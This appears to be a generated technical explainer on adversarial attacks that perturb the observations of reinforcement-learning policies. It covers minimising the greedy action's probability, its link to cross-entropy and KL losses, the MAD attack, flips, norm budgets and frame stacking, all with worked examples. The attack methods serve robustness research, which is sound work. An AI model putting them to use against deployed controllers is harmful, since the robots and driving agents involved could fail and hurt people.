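# Attacking stochastic policies by lowering the probability of their greedy action

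## How a policy acts on a perturbed observation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a robot simulator, and training reinforces behaviour that earns reward. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that tiny changes to a fully trained agent's input can make it fail badly. They attacked agents that played four Atari games from screen images. In many cases, changes too small to register in an ordinary 8-bit image cut the score by half or more.

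Many agents sample their actions from probabilities that a neural network assigns to every available action. An obvious attack is to search for the small change to the input that most reduces the probability of the action that was most likely under the original input.

### States, actions and return

At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, a complete description of the situation. For a simulated robot, the state might be a list of joint angles and velocities. The agent chooses an action $a$. The environment then returns a reward $r$, a number that may be negative, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. These probabilities are the dynamics. This setup is a Markov decision process, because what comes next depends only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from start to finish.

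Training aims at a high return, the total reward over an episode. Often the sum includes a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is discounted to about 37% of its original value. Many algorithms also learn a critic, which estimates the expected return from a state, $V(s)$, or from taking a particular action in that state, $Q(s,a)$.

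A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives each action a probability. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its guide to reinforcement learning, distinguishes the state from the observation, which is what the agent receives, and notes that the literature writes $s$ for both. This shortcut is normally harmless, but under attack the observation differs from the state.

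### What a policy network outputs

When the agent has a fixed menu of actions, the network ends in one raw score $z_a$ (a logit) per action, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

For example, a car approaching an obstacle can steer left, go straight or steer right. If these actions have scores of 2.0, 0.75 and 0.05, their probabilities are about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, respectively.

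A robot's motors need real numbers rather than a choice from a fixed set of actions, so the policy usually outputs a Gaussian distribution. The network computes a mean action $\mu(s)$, and the agent adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, separately for each motor. In the PPO implementation that OpenAI describes, $\sigma$ is learned in training but does not depend on the state. An attacker who alters the input of such a network can therefore shift the mean but not change $\sigma$.

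*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy, then raises the probability of the actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. It clips the objective so that there is no incentive for one update to move the probabilities far. PPO needs a stochastic policy because each update follows the gradient of $\log \pi(a|s)$ for the actions the agent drew, and because drawing actions at random makes the agent try different ones. *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (Yi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still describes PPO as the standard approach in robotics.

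### Sampling and the greedy action

After training, the agent can use the same network either to sample each action according to its probability or to take the greedy action $a^*$, the most probable one, every time. For a Gaussian policy, the greedy action is the mean.

Whether a policy samples its actions or acts without randomness can matter a good deal even without an attacker. Yi and colleagues trained a humanoid robot policy to follow a two-and-a-half-minute dance and ran it in simulation with random pushes. Its average return was 38.4 with random sampling and 45.5 without, though the standard deviation was above 20 in both cases. For some of their robot-arm policies, before any reinforcement learning, switching off the randomness raised the success rate from around 10% to over 70%. These are flow policies, which turn a random starting point into an action through a series of small steps,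 so the figures may not carry over to a plain Gaussian policy, but they show why an engineer might train with randomness and deploy without it.

Some algorithms produce policies that are deterministic by design. A deep Q-network (DQN), for example, learns $Q(s,a)$ for every action and takes the action with the highest value.

### One attacked time step

The attacker changes the input by $\delta$, whose size can be at most the budget $\varepsilon$. A single step then runs as follows.

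1. The environment is in its true state $s$. The attacker reads $s$ and picks a $\delta$ within the budget.
2. The policy receives the attacked observation $s+\delta$ and computes $\pi(\cdot|s+\delta)$.
3. The agent samples an action $a$ from that distribution, or takes the most probable one.
4. The environment pays the reward for doing $a$ in $s$, and moves to a new state drawn from $p(\cdot|s,a)$.

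The perturbation never enters the environment, so at the next step the attacker starts again from the new true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this setting its usual formal name, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) stress in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that any loss under such an attack must come from the agent choosing a poor action, since rewards and dynamics are unchanged. For example, in one of the attacks by Huang and colleagues on the game Pong, the altered pixels drew a fake ball below the real one, the agent played the wrong move, and the real ball went past the paddle.

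The attack perturbs the agent's observations, while the others in the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alter its actions, its rewards, the environment's dynamics, or the data and model behind its training.

In the car example, suppose a perturbation changes the action probabilities from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.40, 0.50, 0.10). An agent that samples still steers left four times in ten. A greedy agent drives straight ahead every time it receives that observation, because the perturbation has caused a flip, meaning that a different action is now the most probable. If a weaker perturbation gives (0.45, 0.44, 0.11) instead, the greedy agent still steers left every time, but the sampling agent's probability of steering left falls by 25 percentage points. The same perturbation can therefore be harmless to one agent and harmful to the other,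 even though both run the same network.

Zhang and colleagues observe that a fixed policy and a fixed attacker rule for choosing $\delta$ in each state together form a single policy, $\pi(a|s+\delta(s))$, acting in an ordinary environment with no attacker. In each state, the attacker can only select among the action distributions that the network already produces at nearby inputs, so the damage depends on how bad the worst of those are.

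Zhang and colleagues' smallest example has three states. The best policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. An attacker shows the agent state 2 whenever the environment is in state 1, and state 1 whenever it is in either of the others. The agent then takes the wrong action every time and collects no reward. A policy that ignores its input and acts at random would do poorly without an attacker, but under this attack it still collects some reward because false observations can't change what it does. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any stochastic one. Zhang and colleagues use the example to prove that this guarantee fails when an attacker can change the observations, so randomness can be useful as a defense as well as in training.

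### Random noise and worst-case noise

In this literature, "state noise" can mean random sensor error, such as a GPS reading that is off by a few metres, or the worst error within the perturbation budget, chosen by an adversary who knows the policy. Results for one are weak evidence about the other.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, put both in one model. A noise mechanism $N(v|s)$ gives the probability that the agent receives $v$ when the true state is $s$. Sensor error spreads that probability over many values of $v$. The adversary is the special case that puts all of it on the single most damaging one. What the agent does on average is then

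$$\pi'(a|s) = \sum_v N(v|s)\,\pi(a|v),$$

so random noise blends the network's behaviour at many nearby inputs, while the adversary gets the worst of them undiluted.

The gap in practice is large. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports PPO returns on two simulated walking tasks, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d:

| Task | No noise | Random noise | Strongest attack |
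|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 2923 | 79 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 4628 | 336 |

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with weaker attacks. Their Hopper agent's score fell from 3168 to 2915 under random noise and to about 734 under their strongest attack.

Geometry partly explains why an adversarial perturbation can lower a score more than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $d$ inputs, with weights of equal size, and each input may change by at most $\varepsilon$. An adversary pushes every input in the direction that lowers the score, so the $d$ small effects add up. Random pushes mostly cancel, and their sum grows only like $\sqrt{d}$. The adversary's effect is therefore about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large. For the Atari agents of Huang and colleagues, whose input was four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, this factor is 168. *Deep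 Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) proves a related result for a simple linear policy: if only a few directions in the input space matter, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to them. The paper presents the extension to deep networks as plausible but does not prove it.

Geometry probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Walker2d's state has only 17 numbers, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 4, which seems small next to a drop from 4628 to 336. How errors add up over time likely matters too, because random errors point in a different direction at each step and partly cancel out, while an adversary can keep pushing the robot towards the same fall.

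Random noise can also severely reduce an agent's return. Sun and colleagues injected noise during training, which harms an agent more than noise added only after training. On the Atari game Breakout, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut a DQN's return to 59% of normal, and a standard deviation of 0.05 cut it to almost nothing. Adversarial noise limited to only 0.001 per input had the same effect.

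### How far the action distribution moves

An attack on a stochastic policy changes its probability distribution over actions from the clean distribution $P$ to the attacked distribution $Q$. Two measures of the distance between $P$ and $Q$ are common in the field.

The total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference:

$$D_{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|$$

The total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at the original and perturbed observations ranges from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they don't overlap. It equals the largest change in the probability of any set of actions, so the probability of the greedy action can't fall by more than this distance.

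The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weighs ratios instead of differences:

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is 0 when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and has no upper limit. It is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to an action that $P$ allows. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value.

For the car, $P = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10)$ and $Q = (0.40, 0.50, 0.10)$. The total variation distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.30+0.30+0) = 0.30$, which here is exactly what steering left has lost. The KL divergence is $0.70\ln(0.70/0.40) + 0.20\ln(0.20/0.50) + 0$, or about 0.21. In the other direction it is about 0.23. A standard inequality ties the two measures together:

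$$D_{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\|Q)}$$

For the car the right-hand side is about 0.32, a little above the true 0.30. Zhang and colleagues rely on this inequality because total variation is awkward to compute for most continuous distributions, while the KL divergence between two Gaussians has a short formula. When the spread does not depend on the state, as in the PPO networks above, the formula reduces to

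$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\frac{\mu_i(s+\delta)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2,$$

with one term for each motor. Only the shift of the mean relative to the spread counts, so halving $\sigma$ quadruples the divergence for the same shift.

Neither measure works well for deterministic policies. If the actions are discrete, total variation is 0 when the chosen action stays the same and 1 when it changes. If they are continuous, even the slightest change in the action makes total variation 1, so Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to such policies before measuring how far a perturbation moves them.

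## Defining the attack and recovering the deterministic case

An attacker who searches for a perturbation needs a single number to push up or down. For a stochastic policy, a natural choice is the probability of the greedy action. The attacker first finds that action at the true state,

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \pi(a|s),$$

and then searches the norm ball, the set of all perturbations within the budget, for the one that makes the action least likely:

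$$\delta^* \in \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \pi(a^*|s+\delta)$$

This is the greedy-action objective. In the car example, $a^*$ is steering left, and the attacker looks for the small change to the input that lowers the probability of steering left furthest below 0.70. The search needs only the policy's output at different inputs, not rewards, a critic or a model of the environment. If two actions tie for most probable at the true state, the attacker picks either as $a^*$.

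The action $a^*$ has to stay fixed during the search. If the attacker recomputed it after every step, then once the perturbation changed the top action, the next step would lower the new top action's probability and push the input back towards the region where the old one is most probable. The search would therefore hover around the decision boundary. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023), which attacks PPO agents on classic control tasks, defines $a^*$ as the top action at the current point of the search. This may be loose notation, but code that followed it literally would have this defect.

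Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call the attack "MinBest" because it minimises the probability of the best action. They write it as the same minimisation carried out in every state, and credit it to Huang and colleagues and two later papers. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, likewise describe the 2017 attack as minimising the probability of the action that is optimal according to the agent.

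The attack lowers the probability of the action that is best according to the agent. Huang and colleagues assume that the policy performs well, so that its most probable action is also the right one. If the policy is wrong in some state, the attack may help the agent there.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Huang and colleagues did not write their attack as a minimisation of a probability. They borrowed a loss from image classification, the cross-entropy between two distributions:

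$$H(p,q) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln q(a)$$

For an image classifier, $p$ puts all its weight on the correct label. Huang and colleagues put all the weight on the greedy action instead. Such a distribution is called one-hot, and $\mathbf{1}_{a^*}$ denotes the one that gives $a^*$ probability 1. Every term of the sum except one then vanishes:

$$H(\mathbf{1}_{a^*}, \pi(\cdot|s+\delta)) = -\ln \pi(a^*|s+\delta)$$

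The negative logarithm rises as the probability falls, so the perturbation that maximises the cross-entropy also minimises $\pi(a^*|s+\delta)$. When the car's probability of steering left falls from 0.70 to 0.40, the loss rises from 0.36 to 0.92. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out this equivalence the same year while objecting to the attack, and their objection is discussed below.

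Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, in *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, arrive at the same attack through the KL divergence. For each frame of a video game, they look for the perturbation that maximises the divergence from the one-hot distribution to the attacked policy. With the usual convention that $0 \ln 0 = 0$, only the term for $a^*$ survives again:

$$D_{KL}(\mathbf{1}_{a^*}\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s+\delta)) = \ln\frac{1}{\pi(a^*|s+\delta)} = -\ln \pi(a^*|s+\delta)$$

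The two losses are therefore equal. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the first distribution, and a one-hot distribution has zero entropy. The one-hot distribution has to come first because the reverse divergence is infinite whenever any other action has positive probability.

Minimising the probability of the greedy action is equivalent to maximising its negative logarithm only for one state at a time. Hussenot and colleagues also compute a single perturbation to add to every frame of an episode by minimising a sum of log-probabilities, which can favour a different perturbation than minimising a sum of probabilities would. Suppose one candidate leaves the greedy action with a probability of 0.5 in each of two frames, while another leaves it with 0.9 and 0.2. The first has the lower sum of probabilities (1.0 against 1.1), but the second has the lower sum of logarithms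 (about −1.71 against −1.39), because the logarithm falls more steeply as the probability approaches zero.

### Policies that always take one action

Let $g(s)$ be the action on which a deterministic policy puts all its probability. Then $a^* = g(s)$, and the objective can take only two values:

$$\pi(a^*|s+\delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(s+\delta) = a^* \\ 0 & \text{if } g(s+\delta) \ne a^* \end{cases}$$

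For a deterministic policy, the minimum is 0 if some perturbation in the ball changes the action, and 1 if none does. Minimising the probability of the greedy action therefore means finding any perturbation that changes the action, which is the usual untargeted attack. The definition covers this case without modification.

All flips are equally good under this objective, whereas the attacker that Venkatesh and colleagues use in training picks the observation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest Q-value at the true state. Pushing the observation further past the decision border also gains nothing, which may partly explain why a crude search often suffices. In *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one gradient step, hurt a DQN on the LunarLander task more than projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many.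 *RoAd-RL* explains this result by arguing that one step is enough to carry the observation across a decision border.

The same reduction applies to a network trained with randomness and deployed without it. Sun, Zheng and colleagues note that removing the randomness changes the set of policies an attacker can produce. A continuous network's action probabilities vary smoothly as the perturbation varies over the ball, so the possible policies form one connected set. If the agent takes only the top action, they are isolated points.

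### Distance from a one-hot policy

The greedy-action objective is also a distance in disguise. Take the total variation distance between the one-hot distribution on $a^*$ and the attacked policy. The greedy action contributes $1-\pi(a^*|s+\delta)$ to the sum of absolute differences. The other actions contribute their own probabilities, which add up to the same amount. Half the total is

$$D_{TV}(\mathbf{1}_{a^*}, \pi(\cdot|s+\delta)) = 1-\pi(a^*|s+\delta).$$

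*CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents that act from images, includes a baseline attack that uses another measure, the Bhattacharyya distance. This distance is $-\ln \sum_a \sqrt{P(a)\,Q(a)}$, where the sum equals 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. If $P$ is one-hot at $a^*$, the distance reduces to $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln Q(a^*)$.

Total variation, KL divergence and Bhattacharyya distance from a one-hot policy all decrease as the attacked policy gives more probability to the one-hot policy's action, so the same perturbation maximises all three. A deterministic clean policy is already one-hot, so attacks that maximise any of these distances between the clean and attacked policies have the same aim.

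For a stochastic policy they can have different aims. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack of Zhang and colleagues maximises the KL divergence from the clean distribution $P$ to the attacked distribution $Q$. Written out, this is

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q) = -P(a^*)\ln Q(a^*) - \sum_{a \ne a^*} P(a)\ln Q(a) - H(P),$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of the clean policy, which the attacker can't change. The first term is the greedy-action loss multiplied by $P(a^*)$. The second term rewards the attacker for making the other actions unlikely too. If the policy gives its greedy action a probability of 0.99, the first term will usually dominate. At 0.40, most of the weight lies elsewhere.

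The table compares two perturbations of a policy that starts at (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). One leads to (0.38, 0.37, 0.25) and the other to (0.40, 0.05, 0.55).

| | (0.38, 0.37, 0.25) | (0.40, 0.05, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | No | Yes |
| Total variation from one-hot | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| KL from one-hot | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Bhattacharyya from one-hot | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Total variation from clean policy | 0.02 | 0.30 |
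| KL from clean policy | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| Bhattacharyya from clean policy | 0.0003 | 0.10 |

All three distances from the one-hot policy are larger for (0.38, 0.37, 0.25), but those from the clean policy are much larger for (0.40, 0.05, 0.55).

The MAD attack can even raise the probability of the greedy action. Suppose that one perturbation moves the car's probabilities from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), and another moves them to (0.79, 0.20, 0.01). The KL divergence from the clean policy is about 0.10 for the first and 0.15 for the second, because the second makes a rare action ten times rarer. The MAD attack would therefore choose the second, which makes the car steer left more often.

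Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues compared the two attacks on four Atari games in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They call the greedy-action attack "Deterministic MAD" and the original MAD attack "Stochastic MAD". They attacked DQN agents and agents trained with A2C, which, like PPO, produces a stochastic policy, and they ran each attack with one gradient step and with ten. The greedy-action attack left the agent with the lower score in 11 of the 16 comparisons and the higher score in four, with one tie.

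Most of the differences between the attacks are small compared with the variation between episodes, and each score is an average over only five episodes. The exception is BeamRider, where the greedy-action attack did clearly more damage every time. With ten steps, it cut the DQN's average score from 2252 to 211, while the MAD attack cut it to 526. Both attacks ruin the agent's performance in nearly every case, so the choice of attack seems to matter much less than whether the agent is attacked at all.

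### Lower probability and flips

If an agent always takes its most probable action, an attack changes its behavior only by making a different action the most probable. The probability of the original greedy action $a^*$ is sometimes, but not always, enough to determine whether this has happened.

If $\pi(a^*|s+\delta)$ is above 1/2, there is no flip, because the other actions together have less than 1/2. If the policy has $K$ actions and $\pi(a^*|s+\delta)$ is below $1/K$, there must be a flip. The other $K-1$ actions then have a total probability above $(K-1)/K$, so their average is above $1/K$, and at least one of them is more probable than $a^*$. Between the two thresholds, whether there is a flip depends on how the remaining probability is divided. For example, if $a^*$ has probability 0.40 and there are two other actions, $a^*$ is still the most probable action when the others have 0.35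 and 0.25, but not when they have 0.05 and 0.55.

With two actions, both thresholds are 1/2, so lowering the probability below 1/2 is the same as causing a flip. The undecided range grows with the number of actions. For an Atari game that uses all 18 joystick actions, it runs from about 0.056 to 0.5.

The upper threshold is useful to a defender because if the lowest value of $\pi(a^*|s+\delta)$ in the ball is above 1/2, no perturbation in the ball can change what a greedy agent does. Showing this requires the true minimum or a proven lower bound on it, since a search that fails to get below 1/2 may have missed a lower value.

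Inside the undecided range, an attacker can miss an available flip. Suppose the ball around a state with probabilities (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) contains both perturbations from the table. The one that leads to (0.40, 0.05, 0.55) makes a greedy agent switch to the third action, but it leaves the probability of $a^*$ at 0.40. The attacker instead chooses the one that leads to (0.38, 0.37, 0.25), because it lowers that probability to 0.38, even though a greedy agent's action stays the same.

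An attacker who wants a flip can target it directly by maximising the gap between the strongest rival and the greedy action:

$$\max_{a \ne a^*} \pi(a|s+\delta) - \pi(a^*|s+\delta)$$

The gap is positive exactly when there is a flip. In the example, it is +0.15 for the perturbation that causes the flip and −0.01 for the other. Zhang and colleagues' defense for DQNs computes the same gap on Q-values instead of probabilities and trains the network to keep it negative throughout the ball. The gap is the better objective for a greedy agent. For an agent that samples its actions, a flip has no special significance, and the probability of $a^*$ directly measures how often the agent still takes that action.

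Neither quantity depends on how good the replacement action is. Pattanaik and colleagues objected that lowering the probability of the best action does not necessarily raise the probability of the worst one, and proposed raising the probability of the action with the lowest Q-value instead. But steering an agent to a chosen action is harder. Hussenot and colleagues found that a single gradient step could stop a DQN from taking its preferred action in Space Invaders, but was not precise enough to make it take a particular other action.

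### Zero gradients and the softmax over Q-values

Most attacks find their perturbation by following a gradient, which measures how the objective responds to a tiny change in each input. This fails for a deterministic policy with discrete actions, because such a policy divides the input space into regions and assigns one action to each. Inside a region, a tiny change to the input leaves the action the same, so the gradient is zero. The gradient is undefined at the borders, where the action jumps, but the borders take up no volume. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker can't use it to choose a direction even when a border is very close.

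Huang and colleagues ran into this problem with their DQN agents. Their solution was to pass the Q-values through a softmax and attack the resulting probabilities:

$$\tilde\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

They used this substitute only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still took the action with the highest Q-value. Hussenot and colleagues, Pattanaik and colleagues, and Sun, Zheng and colleagues all do the same. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) keeps a similar separation for a Q-network that controls voltages. Its attack loss compares the policy with a target distribution, which is not used to choose actions or update the Q-values. A PPO agent that acts greedily poses the same difficulty, and *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* handles it by differentiating the function on which the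 final choice of action is based.

The softmax preserves the order of the Q-values, so a change in the most probable action under $\tilde\pi$ is also a change in the action the agent takes. But $\tilde\pi(a^*|s+\delta)$ is not the probability that the agent takes $a^*$. Q-values of 10.02, 10.00 and 9.98 give softmax probabilities of about 0.340, 0.333 and 0.327, although the agent takes the first action every time. For a DQN, it therefore makes sense to report how often the attack changes the agent's action, and to treat a fall in the softmax probability only as a guide for the search.

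The substitute also brings back the problem of missed flips, and here the attacker has a remedy that a true stochastic policy does not offer. Huang and colleagues set the temperature of the softmax, a number $T$ that divides every Q-value before the exponential, to 1. Nothing in the agent's behaviour depends on that choice, so the attacker can change it. A lower temperature makes the distribution more concentrated, and the odds against the greedy action are then governed by its strongest rival:

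$$T \ln \frac{1-\tilde\pi_T(a^*|s+\delta)}{\tilde\pi_T(a^*|s+\delta)} \;\to\; \max_{a \ne a^*} Q(s+\delta,a) - Q(s+\delta,a^*) \quad \text{as } T \to 0$$

The gap on the right-hand side determines whether there is a flip. Suppose the probabilities in the earlier table came from Q-values at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature turns (0.38, 0.37, 0.25) into roughly (0.42, 0.40, 0.18), and (0.40, 0.05, 0.55) into roughly (0.34, 0.01, 0.65). The perturbation that causes the flip now has the lower probability for $a^*$, so the attacker would find it.

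### A three-action example

A small policy shows how the effect depends on the budget. The state has two numbers, $s = (0.6, 0.4)$, and the policy computes three scores from it:

$$z = Ws, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The scores are 1.2, 0.8 and −1.0. The softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.561, 0.376 and 0.062, so action 1 is the greedy action. The attacker may change each of the two numbers by at most $\varepsilon$, which is an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

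This case is simple enough to solve exactly. Dividing the softmax through by $e^{z_1}$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\pi(1|s)} = 1 + e^{2(s_2-s_1)} + e^{-3s_1-s_2},$$

and the attacker wants the right-hand side to be as large as possible. Lowering $s_1$ increases both exponentials. Raising $s_2$ increases the first and decreases the second, but at every budget considered here the first effect is larger. The best perturbation is therefore $\delta = (-\varepsilon, +\varepsilon)$, with these results:

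| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.561 | 0.376 | 0.062 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.515 | 0.422 | 0.063 | No |
| 0.08 | 0.487 | 0.450 | 0.063 | No |
| 0.10 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | Tie |
| 0.20 | 0.376 | 0.561 | 0.062 | Yes |

With a budget of 0.05, the attack lowers the probability of action 1 by 4.6 percentage points, to 0.515, which affects only an agent that samples its actions. Because 0.515 is the true minimum and is above 1/2, no perturbation of this size can change the greedy action.

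The MAD attack has much less information to guide it at this budget. The KL divergence from the clean policy is 0.0046 for $\delta = (-0.05, +0.05)$ and 0.0045 for the opposite perturbation, which raises the probability of action 1 to 0.606. The divergence has its minimum at the clean state, so it is flat there and rises almost equally in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for Gaussian policies, its gradient is zero at the clean state, so a gradient search has to start elsewhere. The greedy-action loss normally has a nonzero gradient at the clean state, which distinguishes the harmful direction from the helpful one.

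At a budget of 0.08, the probability of action 1 is below 1/2, but the greedy action has not flipped. It flips just above 0.10, when the probability of action 1 is about 0.468, inside the undecided range between 1/3 and 1/2. At a budget of 0.20, the perturbation swaps the two inputs, which also swaps the probabilities of actions 1 and 2. A sampling agent still takes action 1 about 38% of the time, while a greedy agent always takes action 2 on this observation. If the three scores were the Q-values of a DQN, the attack would not change the agent's choice in this state at any budget below 0.10, but at 0.20 the agent would always choose action 2.

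## Choosing the norm ball and the attacker's access

How far an attacker can lower $\pi(a^*|s+\delta)$ depends on the allowed perturbations and on what the attacker knows about the policy. Two attacks with the same $\varepsilon$ can differ greatly in strength if they use different norms or units, or if one has more access to the network.

### Matching budgets across norms

Most attacks measure the size of a perturbation of $d$ inputs with one of three norms:

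$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the largest single change, so the attacker can alter every input a little. An $\ell_1$ budget limits the total change, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few inputs. An $\ell_2$ budget lies in between. It allows large changes to single inputs, but each change counts toward the limit in proportion to its square.

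To compare the norms, Huang and colleagues took a perturbation that changes every input by exactly $\varepsilon$ and used its size in each norm as the budget. For their Atari agents, which receive 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ gives these budgets:

| Norm | Matched budget | Value | Example of an allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\varepsilon$ | 0.001 | Every pixel by a quarter of a grey level |
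| $\ell_2$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ | 0.168 | One pixel by 43 grey levels |
| $\ell_1$ | $\varepsilon d$ | 28.2 | 28 pixels from black to white |

Matched budgets do not give the attackers equal power. The $\ell_\infty$ ball is contained in the matched $\ell_2$ ball, which is contained in the matched $\ell_1$ ball, so the lowest achievable probability of the greedy action can only fall or stay the same from one row of the table to the next. Huang and colleagues found that the $\ell_1$ attack did the most damage at a given $\varepsilon$, as one would expect from this nesting.

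The gap is widest when the policy depends on few inputs. Suppose it responds only to the sum of 100 of the 28,224 inputs. With the budgets in the table, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift that sum by 0.1, an $\ell_2$ attacker by about 1.7 and an $\ell_1$ attacker by up to 28.

### What a budget means in physical units

An ordinary image stores each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. When these values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1/255 is one grey level, the smallest change the image can record. Rounding would erase an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.001, so the attacker has to alter the values after the software has rescaled them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) show that noise with a budget of 15/255, about 6% of the brightness range, is easy to see.

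In MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind Hopper and Walker2d, the inputs are joint angles, velocities and similar quantities. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant, according to Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*. Zhang and colleagues apply such budgets to normalised states. PPO code commonly tracks the mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $k_i$ of each input during training, and gives the network

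$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{s_i - m_i}{k_i}.$$

A budget of $\varepsilon$ on $\hat{s}$ therefore allows a change of $\varepsilon k_i$ in the physical quantity. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, a budget of 0.05 allows a change of 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. If the joint's speed has a standard deviation of 3 radians per second, the same budget allows a change of 0.15 radians per second.

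The standard deviations come from the agent's own experience, so two PPO agents attacked with the same $\varepsilon$ can face physical errors of different sizes. An agent that moved more widely in training has larger $k_i$, so its attacker can make larger physical changes. To compare the agents fairly, the evaluator should convert the budget into physical units or use the same normalisation for both. The evaluator should also freeze $m_i$ and $k_i$ so that the attacked observations don't change the normalisation during the test.

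Some attacks instead set the budget before normalisation. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this, with budgets from 0.003 in a driving simulator to 0.20 for simulated cars and drones. These budgets are not comparable with the MuJoCo ones. If an input has a standard deviation of 0.01, a raw budget of 0.05 lets the attacker move it by five standard deviations.

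The attacked observation must also stay within the range of valid inputs. Otherwise the attacker could make a pixel darker than black, a value that no camera produces and the network never saw in training, and the test would overstate the danger. Hussenot and colleagues clip every attacked pixel to the range from 0 to 255, and Venkatesh and colleagues define the allowed set as the ball intersected with the valid states. Clipping never takes a perturbation out of the ball, because it only moves inputs back towards their true values. But it can leave part of the perturbation budget unused, especially in games with a black background, where darkening a background pixel has no effect.

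Clipping each number in a perturbed observation to its valid range does not guarantee that the observation describes a possible state. Some control tasks represent an angle by its sine and cosine, whose squares must add up to 1. An attacker who changes them independently can produce a pair that corresponds to no angle, even though both numbers are in range.

### Stacked frames and constant masks

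An Atari agent usually receives the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way objects are moving. Huang and colleagues perturbed all four. Hussenot and colleagues objected that three of these frames are already in the agent's memory, so the attacker would have to rewrite that memory. In some implementations, the attacker also perturbs the same frame again at later steps, which exceeds the attack's budget: after four perturbations of up to $\varepsilon$ each, a pixel could have moved by $4\varepsilon$.

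Their own attack changes only the newest frame $o_t$. In terms of the greedy-action objective, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\eta\| \le \varepsilon} \pi(a^*|\tilde{o}_{t-3}, \tilde{o}_{t-2}, \tilde{o}_{t-1}, o_t+\eta),$$

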